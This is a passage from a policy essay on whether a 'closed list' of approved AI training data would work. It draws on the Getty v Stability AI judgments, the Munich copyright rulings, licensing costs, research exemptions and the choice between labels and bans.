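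Getty then argued that the model was an "infringing copy", which British law forbids a business to import or distribute. The term includes an article whose making would have infringed copyright if it had taken place in the UK. Getty warned that if the model did not count, companies could do the copying abroad and import the results.

In *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), the High Court judge Joanna Smith rejected Getty's claim under the rule on imports. She held that an infringing copy must have contained a copy at some point, even if only briefly. Both sides agreed that Stable Diffusion's weights did not store the photographs. Training had required copies, but the weights had never contained any, so the model was not an infringing copy.

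She also decided what would follow if she were wrong. An "article" need not be a physical object, so downloading the model's weights to a computer in the UK counts as importing it. There had been many such downloads, perhaps millions. But people who used Stable Diffusion through Stability's website did not import it, because the model stayed on servers abroad.

If closed-list legislation copied this rule on imports, it would cover open-weight models but not the same models offered as an online service. That would be a poor result, since the service might have far more users. The legislation would need to cover anyone who offers a model to people in the country, as the AI Act does.

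Getty had more success with a claim about the model's output. The judge found that Stability had infringed Getty's trade marks because some of the generated pictures contained imitations of its watermark. This claim didn't depend on where Stability had trained the model. A performance rule has the same advantage, because officials can test a foreign model without knowing how its developer made it.

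Six weeks later, in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), the High Court judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", which she described as a new question on which reasonable lawyers might disagree. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* announced the hearing at the Court of Appeal in 2026.

Popple and Acton (2026) explain that the appeal in the Getty case will not settle whether Stable Diffusion stores copies of its training pictures, because Getty never alleged that at the trial. A victory for Getty would make it riskier to distribute open weights in the UK for models trained abroad without a licence, but it would not create a list of permitted data.

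A Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised. In a later case against Suno, an American company whose model generates music, the same court also ruled on training in the United States. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges applied American law and spent 30 pages on its fair use doctrine. They found that Suno had taken songs from YouTube by getting round download restrictions.

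The Munich court judged foreign training by foreign law, while the AI Act applies a European standard to it. The court's method avoids imposing one country's rules on another, but a court using it could not enforce a closed list against a model trained in a country without one. A claim based on memorised works would also cover only the small part of the training data that users can extract from the model.

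### Who could afford to comply?

A short list of cheap ingredients affects large and small brewers in much the same way, but training data can be expensive, and some of it has only one owner. Mills (2026), in *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*, calls Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with book authors a new ceiling for AI copyright exposure. The payment of about $3,000 per book was compensation for piracy, not a licence fee, but it gives a sense of scale. If a book has about 100,000 tokens, a trillion tokens would take ten million books, which would cost $30 billion at $3,000 each and $300 million at 1% of that price.

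A company with a hundred million customers can spread such a cost much more easily than a start-up. Some incumbents also own large collections of data. Google has YouTube, and Meta has Facebook and Instagram, so both could ask for approval of data that their competitors can't get. If legislators approved existing models as teachers, the companies that built those models before the list took effect would gain a further advantage.

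Owners of large archives would become more powerful too. Getty manages works by hundreds of thousands of photographers, and detailed captions make these works particularly useful for training. A developer could license millions of pictures from Getty in one contract, but couldn't practicably negotiate with every photographer. If Getty sold exclusive rights to one developer, the others would lose an important source. An authority could prevent this by listing a source only if its owner offers it to everyone on the same terms.

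Hacker favours letting developers use copyrighted works without prior permission and pay according to what their models produce. A newcomer with few users would then presumably owe little, which could make copyright less of an obstacle. But this approach would conflict with a closed list that required a licence before training.

Many newcomers also rely on foreign open-weight models, which they download and adapt because they can't afford to pretrain a large model themselves. If a list excluded every model with unlisted or unknown ingredients, these developers would lose the models they build on, while the largest companies could train replacements. For a start-up, this loss might matter more than the price of books.

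Legislators could exempt smaller training runs. The AI Act already presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, as Hacker notes. The larger Apertus model, at about 6.3 × 10^24, would fall below that threshold. But a developer could stay below it by training a small model on the answers of a large one, so the exemption would need a rule about models whose answers are used for training.

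### Exemptions for research

German beer law allowed brewers to apply for exemptions for scientific experiments, and AI researchers would need something similar. EleutherAI could measure the effect of filtering only because it also trained a model on the unfiltered text. Without an exemption, nobody could lawfully test whether a closed list made models safer or just less capable.

EU copyright law already has an exception for text and data mining by research organisations and cultural heritage institutions. Hacker explains that it covers only bodies that are non-profit or reinvest all their profits in research. Commercial developers have to respect owners' opt-outs, so a university laboratory might be allowed to train on a text that a start-up founded by its former students could not use.

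Companies can also use a research exemption to get around the list. Stability trained Stable Diffusion on datasets from LAION, a German non-profit that had compiled links to images on the web. A closed list could let researchers study such data but forbid anyone to release a model trained on it or use that model's outputs to train a commercial one. This would close the loophole, but it would also stop other researchers from examining the models.

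### Could a common list help small developers?

Defenders of a closed list could reply that small developers already face legal costs they can't afford. Getty and Stability fought over Getty's training claims, "at vast expense" in the judge's words, until Getty dropped them at the closing speeches. Judges in London and Munich disagree about whether a model can contain a copy of a work it was trained on. A small developer that can't hire lawyers in both cities, as a large company can, may avoid any data that looks risky.

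With a common list, one authority would do the checking for everyone. Building the Common Pile required inspecting 1,000 web domains by hand, and every other careful developer now has to repeat such work or trust someone else's. The European Court of Justice required approvals of additives to apply generally, so one company's successful application also helps its competitors. That is good for newcomers, although companies may wait for someone else to pay for the application.

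Whether a closed list would be fair to newcomers depends on what legal protection approval provides. Many small companies might welcome the list if using only listed data protected them from copyright claims. If copyright owners could still sue them, the list would add rules without removing the uncertainty about copyright. Legislators would have to compensate owners or get their consent before protecting developers from these claims, so someone would still have to pay for the data.

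In a June 2022 internal chat that the High Court used as evidence, Stability's staff discussed training only on public-domain data, depending on how the "PR/legal fight" went. That choice might have been more attractive if a ready-made list had offered legal protection, but Stability would still have had fewer pictures than competitors who took the risk.

### A label for some or a ban on the rest

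The 1987 judgment favoured labels over bans. A government could do the same for AI by reserving a protected mark for developers who follow the list and letting everyone else sell models without it. Fairly Trained's certificate already works this way for copyright. A newcomer could start without the mark and apply later, and foreign developers could apply on the same terms.

Labels can also have a strong effect when big buyers insist on them, as the planned supermarket boycotts suggest. A hospital group might buy only listed models, or a cloud company might refuse to host unlisted ones. Small developers would then need the label to reach many customers, even if it were legally voluntary, so the authority would have to keep applications cheap and quick.

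A label works best when the buyer bears the risk. Someone who dislikes additives can choose another beer, and a publisher who wants to avoid copyright disputes can choose a certified model. But the victim of a biological attack has no say in which model the attacker uses, and the attacker would look for a model without the label. Only a ban could directly restrict the supply of dangerous knowledge.

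Even then, a ban on every unlisted model would be hard to justify if most posed no such danger. The reasoning in the beer case would favour a narrower rule that excluded specific hazardous data and let developers show that their models were safe. Officials could enforce that rule against companies that sell or host models in the country. They would have much less control over individuals who download weights from abroad, especially once copies have spread to many websites.
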